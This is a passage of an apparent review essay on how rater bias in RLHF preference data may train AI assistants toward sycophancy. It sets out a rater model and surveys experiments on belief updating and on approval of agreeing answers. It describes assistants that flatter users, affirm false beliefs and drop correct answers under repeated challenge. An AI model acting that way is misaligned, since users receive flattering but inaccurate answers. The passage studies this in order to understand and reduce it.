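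The tasks are a bigger limitation. Most participants had formed their leaning about a minute earlier, on a question they may never have considered before. The stakes were usually a few dollars, and Barron found no asymmetry when the sums were modest. A user who asks whether she was right to leave her husband has much more reason to resist an opposing argument. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when it involves a person's identity or self-image. They cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues of four divisive political issues, in which standard models had no effect, but versions made deliberately more or less sycophantic sometimes shifted people's attitudes.

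### Learning how reliable the assistant is

People also form beliefs about the AI itself, and these should determine how much weight they give its answers. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied how 240 people learned about an AI's accuracy. The researchers fixed that accuracy at 30% for checking grammar, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer or give their own, learned whether the AI was right, and estimated the chance that it would be right next time.

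How much someone should change her estimate after one result depends on how firmly she held it. Suppose she thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it answer six out of ten questions correctly. One more correct answer should raise her estimate to 7 in 11, or 64%, while a wrong answer should lower it to 6 in 11, or 55%. If she held it only as firmly as if she had seen three correct answers out of five, the same results should take her to 67% or 50%. The researchers measured how firm each participant's opinion was by asking her before each task what she would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one.

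Participants updated conservatively, moving in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Their estimated change was 0.52 times the Bayesian change when Biswas and colleagues used only the most coherent replies to the advance questions, and 0.47 to 0.49 times under looser rules for including replies. This result does not show whether they updated asymmetrically, because the main analysis combined the AI's successes and failures. People who responded fully to successes and hardly at all to failures could also average half the Bayesian change.

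Impressions from one task also affected the next. A participant whose final estimate was ten points higher in one task started the following task about three points higher. The researchers treat this carryover as an error because the tasks were unrelated. It may have been partly reasonable, though, since the same AI performed all three tasks and participants did not know in advance how much its accuracy would vary.

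#### Reports that do not move

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate*, and their results complicate the finding of conservatism. In 67.3% of reports, participants did not change their estimates at all. When they did, their average response was 0.95 times the Bayesian one, compared with 0.49 across all reports.

The results don't show that people updated almost perfectly whenever they updated at all, because some reports of no change may reflect rounding or an unwillingness to adjust the slider for a small change, rather than unchanged beliefs. For example, if someone rounds her estimates to the nearest ten and her belief rises by four points, she will usually report no change and otherwise report a change of ten. A researcher who looked only at the reports that moved would think she had responded two and a half times as strongly as she had.

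Biswas and colleagues also compared 18 models of how each participant's estimates changed over a task. A model in which the estimate never changed fit best in 35.5% of cases. The runner-up, which fit best in 26.1%, had separate learning rates for when the AI did better than expected and when it did worse. A learning rate is how much a person corrects their estimate, as a fraction of the gap between what they expected and the result.

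That second model describes asymmetric updating, but ten rounds are too few to identify it reliably. When the researchers simulated people who followed the model, their method identified it only 40% of the time. In the real data, estimates were slightly less likely to change after the AI was right than after an equally surprising failure. People could be paying more attention to failures, or those who already rated the AI highly could have had little room to raise their estimates.

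#### An asymmetry without a motive

In an experiment where people learned to interpret an AI's confidence scores, they responded differently to its successes and failures. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's guess about which colour was most common and its stated confidence. Participants then judged whether the guess was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the only useful clue was how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. Each correct judgement earned a cent whether the AI was right or wrong, so participants had no reason to want either outcome.

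The AI was right half the time in every condition, but for some participants it was overconfident and for others underconfident. Over 50 rounds, both groups learned to correct for this, and their accuracy rose from 55–62% in the first ten rounds to almost 90% in the last ten. Li and Steyvers fitted a model with separate learning rates for rounds in which the AI was right and rounds in which it was wrong. They report that the two rates differed, and that people prioritized the most informative errors in their own predictions.

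The overconfident AI's errors were more informative than its correct guesses. It was typically nearly 90% confident when it was right, so a participant who expected those guesses to be correct learned little from them. When it was wrong, it was typically about 50% confident. Participants began by thinking that an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time, so they learned more from these errors, and it was sensible to respond more to them. This counts as asymmetric updating only if people responded differently to evidence of equal strength, and a difference in learning rates doesn't establish that.

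For another group, the researchers reversed the scores, so that the AI was more often right when its stated confidence was low. In the later rounds, 44% of this group failed to reach 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Like everyone else, they had started out believing that higher confidence meant higher accuracy, and most of the evidence contradicted this. Confirmation bias could produce this result, but so could the difficulty of learning an unfamiliar rule.

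### Measuring the strength of an AI's advice

The study of the AI's accuracy in three tasks came closest to the economists' experiments with signals of known strength. Each result was clearly a success or a failure, and the researchers could calculate how far a participant's estimate should move. Researchers could test for asymmetry with the same design by estimating the responses to successes and failures separately. But that test would show how people learn about an AI, and a rater's reaction to a correction also depends on her beliefs about the subject.

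None of these experiments measured how much weight people give to an AI's agreement or contradiction when they already have a view on the question. To measure this, researchers could ask participants for the probability that a claim is true, show them a verdict from an AI of known accuracy, and ask again. If a participant is 60% sure of the claim and the AI is right three times in four, she should move to 82% if it agrees and 33% if it contradicts her. Giving some participants a reason to want the claim to be true would help separate the good-news effect from confirmation bias.

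Telling participants the AI's accuracy might not be enough, since they may not believe the figure. Someone who thinks the AI is right only 60% of the time should move to 69% or 50% instead. Researchers should therefore ask participants how accurate they think the AI is before showing them its verdict. Participants may lower their estimate after the AI contradicts them, and using that lower estimate would count their prior belief twice and could hide the bias the researchers are looking for.

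## How a rater's belief can enter a rating

A rater's belief can affect training only by changing which of two answers she picks. A simple model of a rater shows how large that effect could be. The model combines the Bradley–Terry formula with findings from the belief experiments described above. It is not an established theory, and its numbers are invented unless a source is named.

### A model of one rater

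Suppose that a rater picks whichever answer seems better to her, and that how good an answer seems has three parts:

perceived quality = true quality + agreement bonus + noise

True quality is the score that a careful judge who knew the facts would give. The agreement bonus here goes to whatever the rater herself believes. Noise covers whatever varies from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness or a misread sentence. If the noise follows a standard bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the rater's choices obey the Bradley–Terry formula:

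P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality lead of A + bonus for A − bonus for B))

If the correct answer about the Great Wall of China is better than the false one by one unit, a rater with no opinion picks it 73% of the time. A rater who believes that the wall is visible from the Moon gives the false answer a bonus of 0.4, which cuts the correct answer's lead to 0.6, and picks the correct answer 65% of the time. A rater who already knows that the wall is not visible from there gives the bonus to the correct answer, which raises its lead to 1.4, and picks it 80% of the time.

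The same bonus causes more wrong choices when the answers are close in quality. If the correct answer were better by only 0.3, the mistaken rater would pick the false one slightly more often than not.

Published agreement rates give a rough idea of how big a unit is. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, the contractors who rated its answers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Two raters judging independently would agree that often if each picked the better answer 84% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1.6 units. A bonus of 0.4 would be a quarter of that. The estimate is rough because the lead varies from pair to pair and raters can also agree through a shared bias.

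### Four sources of the bonus

The model treats the bonus as one number, but several different processes could produce it.

The rater may simply be mistaken. She then infers, as Bayes' rule allows, that an answer contradicting her belief is probably bad, and she rates it lower than one that agrees with her. If another source proves her wrong, that preference should reverse.

She may also give too little weight to the evidence in the answer. Suppose she is 80% sure that the wall is visible, and the correct answer contains evidence against this with a strength of 2. Her confidence should fall to 35%, and she should think the answer is probably right. If she gives the evidence half its proper weight, her confidence falls only to 60% and she still thinks the answer is probably wrong. To detect this, researchers would have to record her belief before and after she reads evidence of known strength,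 both for and against that belief. A rater who is merely mistaken would give the evidence its full weight each time.

Unequal checking works differently because it affects ratings only when an answer has faults. Researchers could plant the same fault in an answer that agrees with the rater and one that doesn't, then ask her to mark every fault she finds. If she stops checking too early when she agrees, she will miss more faults in the agreeing answer. That answer's bonus should disappear when neither answer has a fault, or when she has to check both equally thoroughly.

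Finally, she may enjoy being told that she is right. She could consider two answers equally accurate and still prefer the one that affirms her. If researchers asked her for both an accuracy mark and an overall preference, this enjoyment would affect only the preference. The effect should also weaken when the answer is addressed to somebody else, whereas a false belief about the wall would count against a correct answer no matter who asked the question. Comparing the two ratings isn't a perfect test, since a rater who is pleased with an answer may give it a higher mark for accuracy too.

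Of these four sources, only the unequal weighting of evidence is asymmetric updating in the strict sense.

### When opposed beliefs cancel

Raters often disagree, and their biases can then offset one another. If half believe the wall is visible and half know it isn't, the correct answer wins 65% of comparisons in the first group and 80% in the second, or about 72% overall. The table shows the lead that a reward model would infer if it could not distinguish the groups.

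| Raters, each with a bonus of 0.4 for her own view | Correct answer wins | Lead the reward model infers |
|---|---|---|
| None has an opinion, so no bonus | 73% | 1.00 |
| Half are mistaken, half are right | 72% | 0.96 |
| Four in five are mistaken | 68% | 0.74 |
| All are mistaken | 65% | 0.60 |

The biases cancel less completely when beliefs are strong. With a bonus of 2, mistaken raters would pick the correct answer 27% of the time and the others 95%. The average is 61%, so the inferred lead would be 0.45, even though the two groups are equal in size and bias. An even split still leaves the better answer ahead, but it can hide much of the difference in quality.

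In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) use a model of the same form for other biases, such as a preference for long answers. Each annotator has a number for how strongly she favours a feature, which is negative if she dislikes it. In one experiment they simulated 60 annotators choosing between answers signed with first names associated with Black or white Americans. Twenty of them had the opposite bias from the other 40. The average bias was 1.13 on the log-odds scale, but the votes on pairs that differed only in the name showed a lead of just 0.70, because the opposing votes partly cancelled out. Even so, after training on these votes with DPO, a small model that had used the favoured names about half the time used them 99% of the time.

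### When they do not cancel

When raters share a bias, collecting more ratings makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. If all of them are mistaken about the wall, the correct answer's win rate will be around 65% however many comparisons they make. The standard error is about five percentage points with 100 comparisons and half a point with 10,000.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters who work under prolonged strain, for example from reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate validation. Their arithmetic also applies to beliefs. If a fifth of ratings come from people whose chance of preferring one kind of answer has risen by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for it rises by three points. Averaging the ratings does not remove this shift, even if every rater works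 independently.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat correlation between raters as a separate problem. People who work for the same contractor in the same city may make similar judgements, so each additional rater brings less new information. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent raters that would be equally informative:

effective number = actual number / (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

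For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective number of raters is about 48. With one rating each, the standard error on a win rate of 65% would be roughly seven percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 independent raters. Correlation does not change the expected win rate, but a developer hires one particular set of groups, and a belief that happens to be common in two or three of them can skew the whole dataset.

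Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer their account as a hypothesis with illustrative figures, and they note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators. The danger is still plausible for small teams, such as the roughly 40 contractors InstructGPT relied on.

Checking whether raters agree will not expose a bias they share. Two raters with no opinion, comparing two equally good answers, will make the same choice half the time. If they share a belief that gives one answer a bonus of 2, they will make the same choice 79% of the time. A developer who took agreement as a sign of careful work would therefore prefer the biased pair. Dropping raters who often disagree with the majority could increase the bias, because some of them may hold beliefs that offset the majority's.

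### The rater's belief and the user's belief

The bonus in the model goes to answers that agree with the rater, who is not always the user. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers talked to the language model themselves and chose the better of two replies. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that customers had written. They had to infer what each customer wanted, and the InstructGPT paper acknowledges that they may sometimes have been wrong.

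The bonus for agreement goes to answers that match the rater's own opinion, which is also the user's opinion when she rates her own conversation but may not be when she rates a stranger's. The table shows the average advantage an answer would gain from affirming the user's view of the Great Wall, leaving quality aside.

| Who rates the answers | User believes the wall is visible | User believes it is not |
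|---|---|---|
| The users themselves | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Strangers, half of whom believe it is visible | 0 | 0 |
| Strangers, 80% of whom believe it is visible | +0.24 | −0.24 |

When users rate the answers they receive, they reward the assistant for agreeing with whoever is asking. If the raters are instead strangers who mostly believe that the wall is visible, they reward it for saying so to everyone, including users who know better. An assistant trained on the strangers' ratings would spread their common misconceptions, which is a fault but not sycophancy.

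The same could happen with politics. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) surveyed 7,434 Americans, whose approval averaged about 0.75 for AI answers written from their own side of an issue and below 0.5 for answers from the opposite side. A team of raters that leaned one way could pass that lean on to users of every political persuasion.

Opposed beliefs also cancel less reliably when users rate their own conversations. A reward model receives the prompt and the answer but not the rater's private opinions. Ferrara and colleagues prove that a model trained with DPO can therefore represent only the bias that annotators share, not the differences between their biases. A user's prompt, however, often reveals her opinion. If half the users say they think the wall is visible and half say they think it isn't, the reward model can learn to favour agreement with the user in both cases.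 Shapira and colleagues also note that a dataset can cover both sides of an issue evenly and still teach a model that agreement is good.

They conjecture that training on ratings by the people who wrote the prompts therefore produces more sycophantic assistants than training on ratings by others, but they do not test this. A direct test would have both the prompt writers and strangers rate the same pairs of answers. Comparing existing datasets is less informative. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that the preference for validating answers differed across three datasets, but these differed in their prompts, raters and instructions as well as in whose conversations people rated.

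A stranger who doesn't share the user's belief can also favour an answer that supports it, perhaps because she thinks that answer is kinder or expects the user to like it more. Raters' instructions could encourage or discourage this. InstructGPT's developers put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, and asked contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The crowdworkers who judged their own conversations were told that "lying isn't helpful" and asked to reward only answers that were both honest and helpful.

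Many comparisons do not involve the rater's beliefs. About 15% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model were questions to answer, while almost half asked for a piece of writing. A rater's choice between two stories about a frog, for example, is unlikely to depend on the rater's beliefs about the subject.

Shapira and colleagues therefore measure the bias using only comparisons between an answer that affirms the user's false view and one that corrects it. They convert the affirming answer's win rate in each pairing to log-odds and take the average. Counting wins alone can give the wrong result. For example, an affirming answer might win 60% of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1% of the time against a tenth, exceptionally clear one. The affirming answer usually wins, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so a reward model that fits these choices will on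 average score the corrections slightly higher.

### Assuming the wrong model of the rater

Standard reward-model training assumes that raters' choices reflect quality and noise, with no agreement bonus. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how badly a mistaken assumption of this kind can mislead a learning system in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In their setting, the system watches a person act and infers which goal best explains her actions. This requires a model of how people pursue goals, which usually assumes that they choose better actions more often but make random mistakes.

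They first prove that, for tasks with a continuous range of actions, even a tiny error in the model of the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred goal. But the proof relies on a contrived example of a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

They also prove that, under a further condition, the expected squared error in the inferred goal is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. The condition is roughly that a person never turns away from an option because it has become more valuable. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Hong and colleagues give a navigation problem in which the condition fails, but many ordinary biases satisfy it.

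Hong and colleagues tested the result on simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a system that assumed near-perfect play gave a wrong estimate of where they were trying to land. The estimate improved as the researchers made the assumed player more like the real ones, and there was no sign that a small error in the model of the player caused a huge error in the estimate.

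Errors in the rater model above are similarly limited. If a developer ignores a bonus of 0.4 that all raters share, the inferred lead is wrong by only 0.4, though that is enough to reverse the order of two close answers. Because some environments magnify small errors, Hong and colleagues measured only the error in the inferred goal, not the harm from acting on it.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared systems that were given the kind of irrationality a simulated person had with systems that always assumed the person's mistakes were random. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. For instance, a short-sighted person may settle for a small reward nearby because she doesn't notice a larger one further off. A system that assumes she can see both will conclude that she doesn't much want the larger one. If a developer knew that every rater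 was mistaken about the wall, and that the bonus was 0.4, they could add 0.4 to the inferred lead of 0.6 and recover the true lead of 1.

### Bias or preference

The developer cannot work out the size of the bonus from the ratings alone. A win rate of 65% fits a true lead of 1 with a bonus of 0.4 for the false answer, but it fits a true lead of 0.6 with no bonus equally well. Ferrara and colleagues prove a general version of this for their model. If annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the developer can work out from the votes how much the annotators' biases differ, but never their average bias.

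Even when raters disagree about whether the wall is visible, their choices don't establish the correct answer's true lead. Raters who believe that the wall is visible choose as if the correct answer led by 0.6, and those who know it isn't choose as if it led by 1.4. This gap of 0.8 could arise with a true lead of 0.6, if only the second group is biased, or 1.4, if only the first group is. If the developer assumes that the biases are equal and opposite, the estimate is 1.

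Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem extends to human behaviour in general. They describe a person by what she wants and by a "planner", which is whatever turns her wants into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. A rater who picks the false answer about the wall may want accuracy and be mistaken, or she may want agreement, or even inaccuracy, and be choosing perfectly. More data on her behaviour would not show which is true, because the proof already assumes we know what she would do in every situation.

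Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not reveal what she wants. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that she wants to do exactly what she does and never errs. An explanation also stays about as simple if both her wants and the way she acts on them are reversed, so that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always fails to get it. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, but they argue for this informally and call it a conjecture.

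Their solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, about what people want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. People must share many of these, since they often agree about each other's motives and mistakes. A developer might assume, for instance, that raters want factual answers to be accurate. She can then find out whether the wall is visible from the Moon without asking the raters, and treat any preference for the false answer as an error. The tests for the four sources of the bonus need a similar assumption, because they too consist of observing what raters do.

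The assumption is harder to defend when an answer has no facts to check. Someone who has just lost a parent and asks whether she did enough may want reassurance for its own sake. A rater who prefers the comforting answer may be biased, or may be right that comfort is part of what makes the answer good, and the ratings would look the same either way.

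## Whether people rate agreeing AI answers more highly

The agreement bonus of 0.4 in the model of a rater was invented. To estimate the real bonus, researchers can search existing preference comparisons for signs that raters favoured agreement, or show people answers that agree or disagree with them and compare the ratings. Results from both methods suggest that people prefer agreement, but it is less clear how much or why.

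### Agreement as a predictor of raters' choices

In an early study from 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed 15,000 of the company's preference comparisons, in which crowdworkers had judged replies in their own conversations. For each pair, the researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which reply was more truthful, more polite, more in agreement with the user, and so on for about two dozen features. Reply A scored +1 on a feature if GPT-4 judged that it had more of that feature than reply B, −1 if it had less, and 0 if the two were alike.

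The researchers then found the weights that best predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these marks:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sum of each feature's weight × its mark))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with A's lead split into one part for each feature. In the Great Wall example, a false answer that agrees with the user would get +1 for agreement and −1 for truthfulness. If the two weights were equal and the answers were otherwise alike, the user would be as likely to choose the false answer as the correct one.

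The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in comparisons that were not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so the formula's features seem to leave out little that would improve a much larger model's predictions.

Other things being equal, raters favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, as well as truthful replies. No feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. An agreeing reply would therefore win at most about 56% of the time against an otherwise identical one, a bonus of 0.24 in log-odds. This is small compared with the typical lead of 1.6 estimated above for InstructGPT's contractors, but few other features mattered more. Agreement stayed among the most predictive features when the researchers removed a sixth of the data or left out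 other features, although assertiveness was sometimes more predictive.

The estimate may reflect more than agreement with beliefs, because GPT-4 was asked which reply agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a user asks for a vegetarian recipe, for example, a reply without meat satisfies her preference without endorsing any opinion of hers. The formula also included relevance to the user's query, which should account for some of these cases but perhaps not all. However, mistakes in GPT-4's labels would tend to make the weight too small, as would the statistical method, which pulls every weight towards zero.

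### When the false answer is convincing

Anthropic used 266 misconceptions to test how often people choose agreement when it conflicts with the truth, which a regression on ordinary conversations doesn't show. The misconceptions included the beliefs that the sun looks yellow from space and that eating carrots improves night vision. For each one, crowdworkers saw a message from a user who held the misconception, then one reply that argued for it and another that explained why it was wrong. Five workers judged each pair, giving 1,330 comparisons in all.

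The workers tended to choose the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The researchers measured this difficulty by the probability of being true that the language model Claude 2 assigned to the misconception. They concluded that people prefer the false reply "a non-negligible fraction of the time".

The experiment gave the false replies several advantages. The researchers instructed a model to write subtle deceptions, generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one a reward model scored highest. They did not select the corrections this way, and they told the workers not to check facts elsewhere. The result is therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate of how often raters make mistakes in everyday work.

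It is also weak evidence of an agreement bonus, because the workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and the researchers did not record what the workers believed. A worker who chose the false reply may have shared the misconception, or she may have had no opinion and found the argument persuasive, in which case she wasn't favouring anything she already believed. The harder misconceptions, which seem more plausible to Claude 2, are probably also more common among people, so we would expect more wrong choices on them under either explanation.

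### Support, balance and opposition

To measure how much more highly people rate answers they agree with, researchers need to know what each rater believes. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* reports a survey that recorded raters' views on 20 American political issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, the researchers took ten questions, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, from Reddit posts. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 answered each question once from each side's perspective and once with a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. The researchers added the default answers of five leading models, making 1,600 answers in total.

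Each participant stated their position on four randomly chosen issues and read one AI answer on each, without knowing which model had written it or how the researchers had instructed the model. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response", from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average approval.

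| What the answer presented | Raters on the conservative side | Raters on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rater's side | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Only the other side | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Differences in how the answers were written cannot explain these gaps, because both sides rated the same answers. A difference of 0.27 is slightly more than one step on the five-point scale.

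An answer that took only the rater's side scored 0.06 higher than a balanced answer, while one that took only the other side scored 0.21 lower. If approval had depended only on how much of the answer the rater agreed with, the balanced answer would have scored about halfway between the other two, at 0.61. It scored about 0.07 more. Perhaps people dislike hearing only the other side more than they enjoy hearing only their own. They may also value balance for its own sake, as many said in their written comments.

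The figures suggest that a mixed group of raters would favour a balanced answer unless the group leaned heavily to one side. If a share p of the raters is on the conservative side, an answer that gives only the conservative case would receive an average of 0.74p + 0.48(1 − p), and a balanced answer 0.68p + 0.69(1 − p). The balanced answer scores higher unless p is above about 78%. The same threshold applies to the share of raters on the liberal side when an answer gives only the liberal case.

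This protection disappears when users rate their own conversations, because an assistant can then give each user her own side of the argument, which both groups rated about 0.06 higher than a balanced answer. (Average approval only roughly predicts which answer would win a direct comparison, since each participant saw just one answer per issue.)

People preferred answers that agreed with them much more strongly on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their side, and on cutting police funding, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Some participants objected to any mention of the other side. One complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers that "there is no place for school vouchers, period".

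The researchers chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing, so a participant who preferred the answer that shared her values wasn't making a factual error. Some participants may also have taken "I approve of this AI response" to mean "I agree with it". The survey is strong evidence that agreement raises approval, but it doesn't show that people would approve of a false answer because it agreed with them.

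### More sycophancy, no higher ratings

Opposition also seemed to matter more than extra support in conversations with an assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions. One version was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, another to be strongly sycophantic, and the fourth to put accuracy before agreement and keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change.

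Each of 200 participants discussed three proposals (stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one randomly assigned version of the assistant. They then rated on five-point scales how respectfully the assistant had treated their viewpoint, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were with the conversation.

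The two percentage columns in the table come from automated tests without participants. The other two show how much higher participants rated each version than the accuracy-first one, after statistical adjustment.

| Version | Answers that affirmed the user | Still correct after repeated challenges | Extra points for respect | Extra points for satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 50% | 82% | – | – |
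| Default | 78% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 45% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Participants also trusted the accuracy-first version 0.52 points less than the default. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default, even though the strongly sycophantic one abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated a more sycophantic assistant very slightly lower than the ordinary one.

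The default version may already have been agreeable enough to satisfy most people. Its average satisfaction score was 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for a higher one. With only about 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could also have missed a small difference. If ratings do level off once answers are agreeable enough, they would reward a developer's model more for not contradicting users than for praising them extravagantly.

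The percentages don't show that participants preferred wrong answers, because nobody in the experiment had to choose between an accurate answer and an agreeable one. Participants discussed policies on which reasonable people disagree, while Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions in the automated tests.

In a second experiment, 198 people drafted emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. People revised more in response to the accuracy-first version's criticism, adding about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with about seven for the mildly sycophantic version. But an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. For this task at least, candid feedback was not clearly more useful, and users who preferred a gentler assistant would have lost little by using one.

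### Agreement or tone

The accuracy-first version also differed from the others in manner. It was instructed to correct users directly, point out flawed assumptions unasked, skip unnecessary praise and keep answers brief, while the sycophantic versions were instructed to be warm. As Naveed and Fain acknowledge, participants may have disliked the disagreement itself, the way the assistant expressed it, or both. Ratings of respect are especially hard to interpret because a user can accept a correction and still find it rude.

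If the accuracy-first assistant wrote shorter answers, part of the gap in ratings could be due to length rather than a dislike of disagreement. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers that people had rated from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points, after controlling for the model that wrote it and the other features they measured. Length had a stronger association with ratings than any of those other features.

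*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 804 people that varied agreement and tone separately, so that their effects could be distinguished. Each participant imagined being in one of four personal disputes, based on Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either supported their imagined actions or sided with the Reddit users. Half the replies of each kind were warm and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like.

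Participants who read the supportive reply rated it higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. These differences remained when the researchers controlled for style, so warmth alone does not explain the preference, at least in advice about personal disputes. This makes it more plausible that disagreement accounted for some, though not necessarily all, of the low ratings in Naveed and Fain's experiment.

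Cheng and colleagues found the same preference in two more experiments. In one, 801 people read similar replies in the neutral style, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat with an AI assistant, sending about eight messages each. The sycophantic assistant in that experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, so the preference does not depend on exaggerated flattery.

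The supportive replies also made participants feel more strongly that they had been in the right, by 62% and 43% in the experiments with imagined disputes and by 25% in the live chat. Participants were less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively.

These results come closer than the political survey to showing that people reward bad answers. In the imagined disputes, participants preferred a reply that contradicted the judgement of people with no stake in the quarrel. However, that judgement came from a Reddit vote, which is a matter of opinion and not an independent check of the facts. The experiments also lacked a neutral reply, so it is unclear how much participants were rewarding support and how much they were penalising criticism.

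The evidence on political conversations is similar. Naveed and Fain cite a 2025 study of divisive political issues by Rathje and colleagues among the studies that found people trust and prefer sycophantic answers. They add that its sycophantic conversations left people with more extreme and more certain attitudes.

### What people say they value

People say they want the truth from AI. In an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, they mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Chen and colleagues examined whether such statements match the ratings people give, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants, who lived in 35 countries, said how important various qualities of AI answers were to them and then held several conversations with AI models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and participants rated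 every answer. After the conversation, they said how much each quality had mattered in their choice of the best answer.

The table gives the average importance of seven qualities on scales that run up to 100.

| Quality of the answer | Importance before any conversation | Importance as a reason for choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 |
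| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | 62.1 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 67.0 |

Before the conversations, participants rated reflecting their own values as the least important quality in an answer. But it was the only quality whose average rating was higher when they explained their choices, so they may have cared about agreement more than they realised.

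The rise also has more ordinary explanations. The study asked for conversations about the participant's values or a controversial topic, where values naturally matter more, and these made up about 60% of the total. Participants could also mark a reason as not applicable, and they did so for values in 21% of the conversations without a set theme. The average excludes those replies, so it leaves out many choices in which values played no part.

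Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to answers that had more of it. The result depended on how they measured the quality. With simple text measures, such as counting numbers and capitalised words to measure informativeness, they found no significant relation on average. But people who cared about a quality did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on it. What people say they value therefore seems to describe the impressions they respond to, but not the text features that create them.

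Chen and colleagues did not directly measure whether answers agreed with the participant's opinions. Their nearest measure was how similar an answer was in meaning to her description of herself, and this similarity made practically no difference to ratings in the later turns of the conversations. That is only weak evidence against the idea that people rate agreeing answers more highly, because an answer can discuss the subjects a person cares about and still contradict her views on them.

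Developers can't find out whether raters favour agreement by asking them what they value. Knowing a participant's stated priorities did not detectably improve predictions of which answers she would prefer. Raters can also be sincere but wrong about why they chose an answer. For example, participants perceived longer answers as more factual, so someone influenced by length might honestly say that she chose an answer for its facts. Similarly, a rater who favours an agreeing answer may believe that she chose it because it was accurate.

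In the political survey, for example, when participants rated fairness instead of approval, they scored answers that presented both sides at most 2% lower on average than answers that took only their own side. They considered an answer that left out their opponents' case about as fair as one that included it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* found that replies to all its questions, including those about bias and trust, were strongly correlated. Asking people to rate accuracy separately may therefore remove only part of the agreement bonus.

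### Connecting ratings to updating

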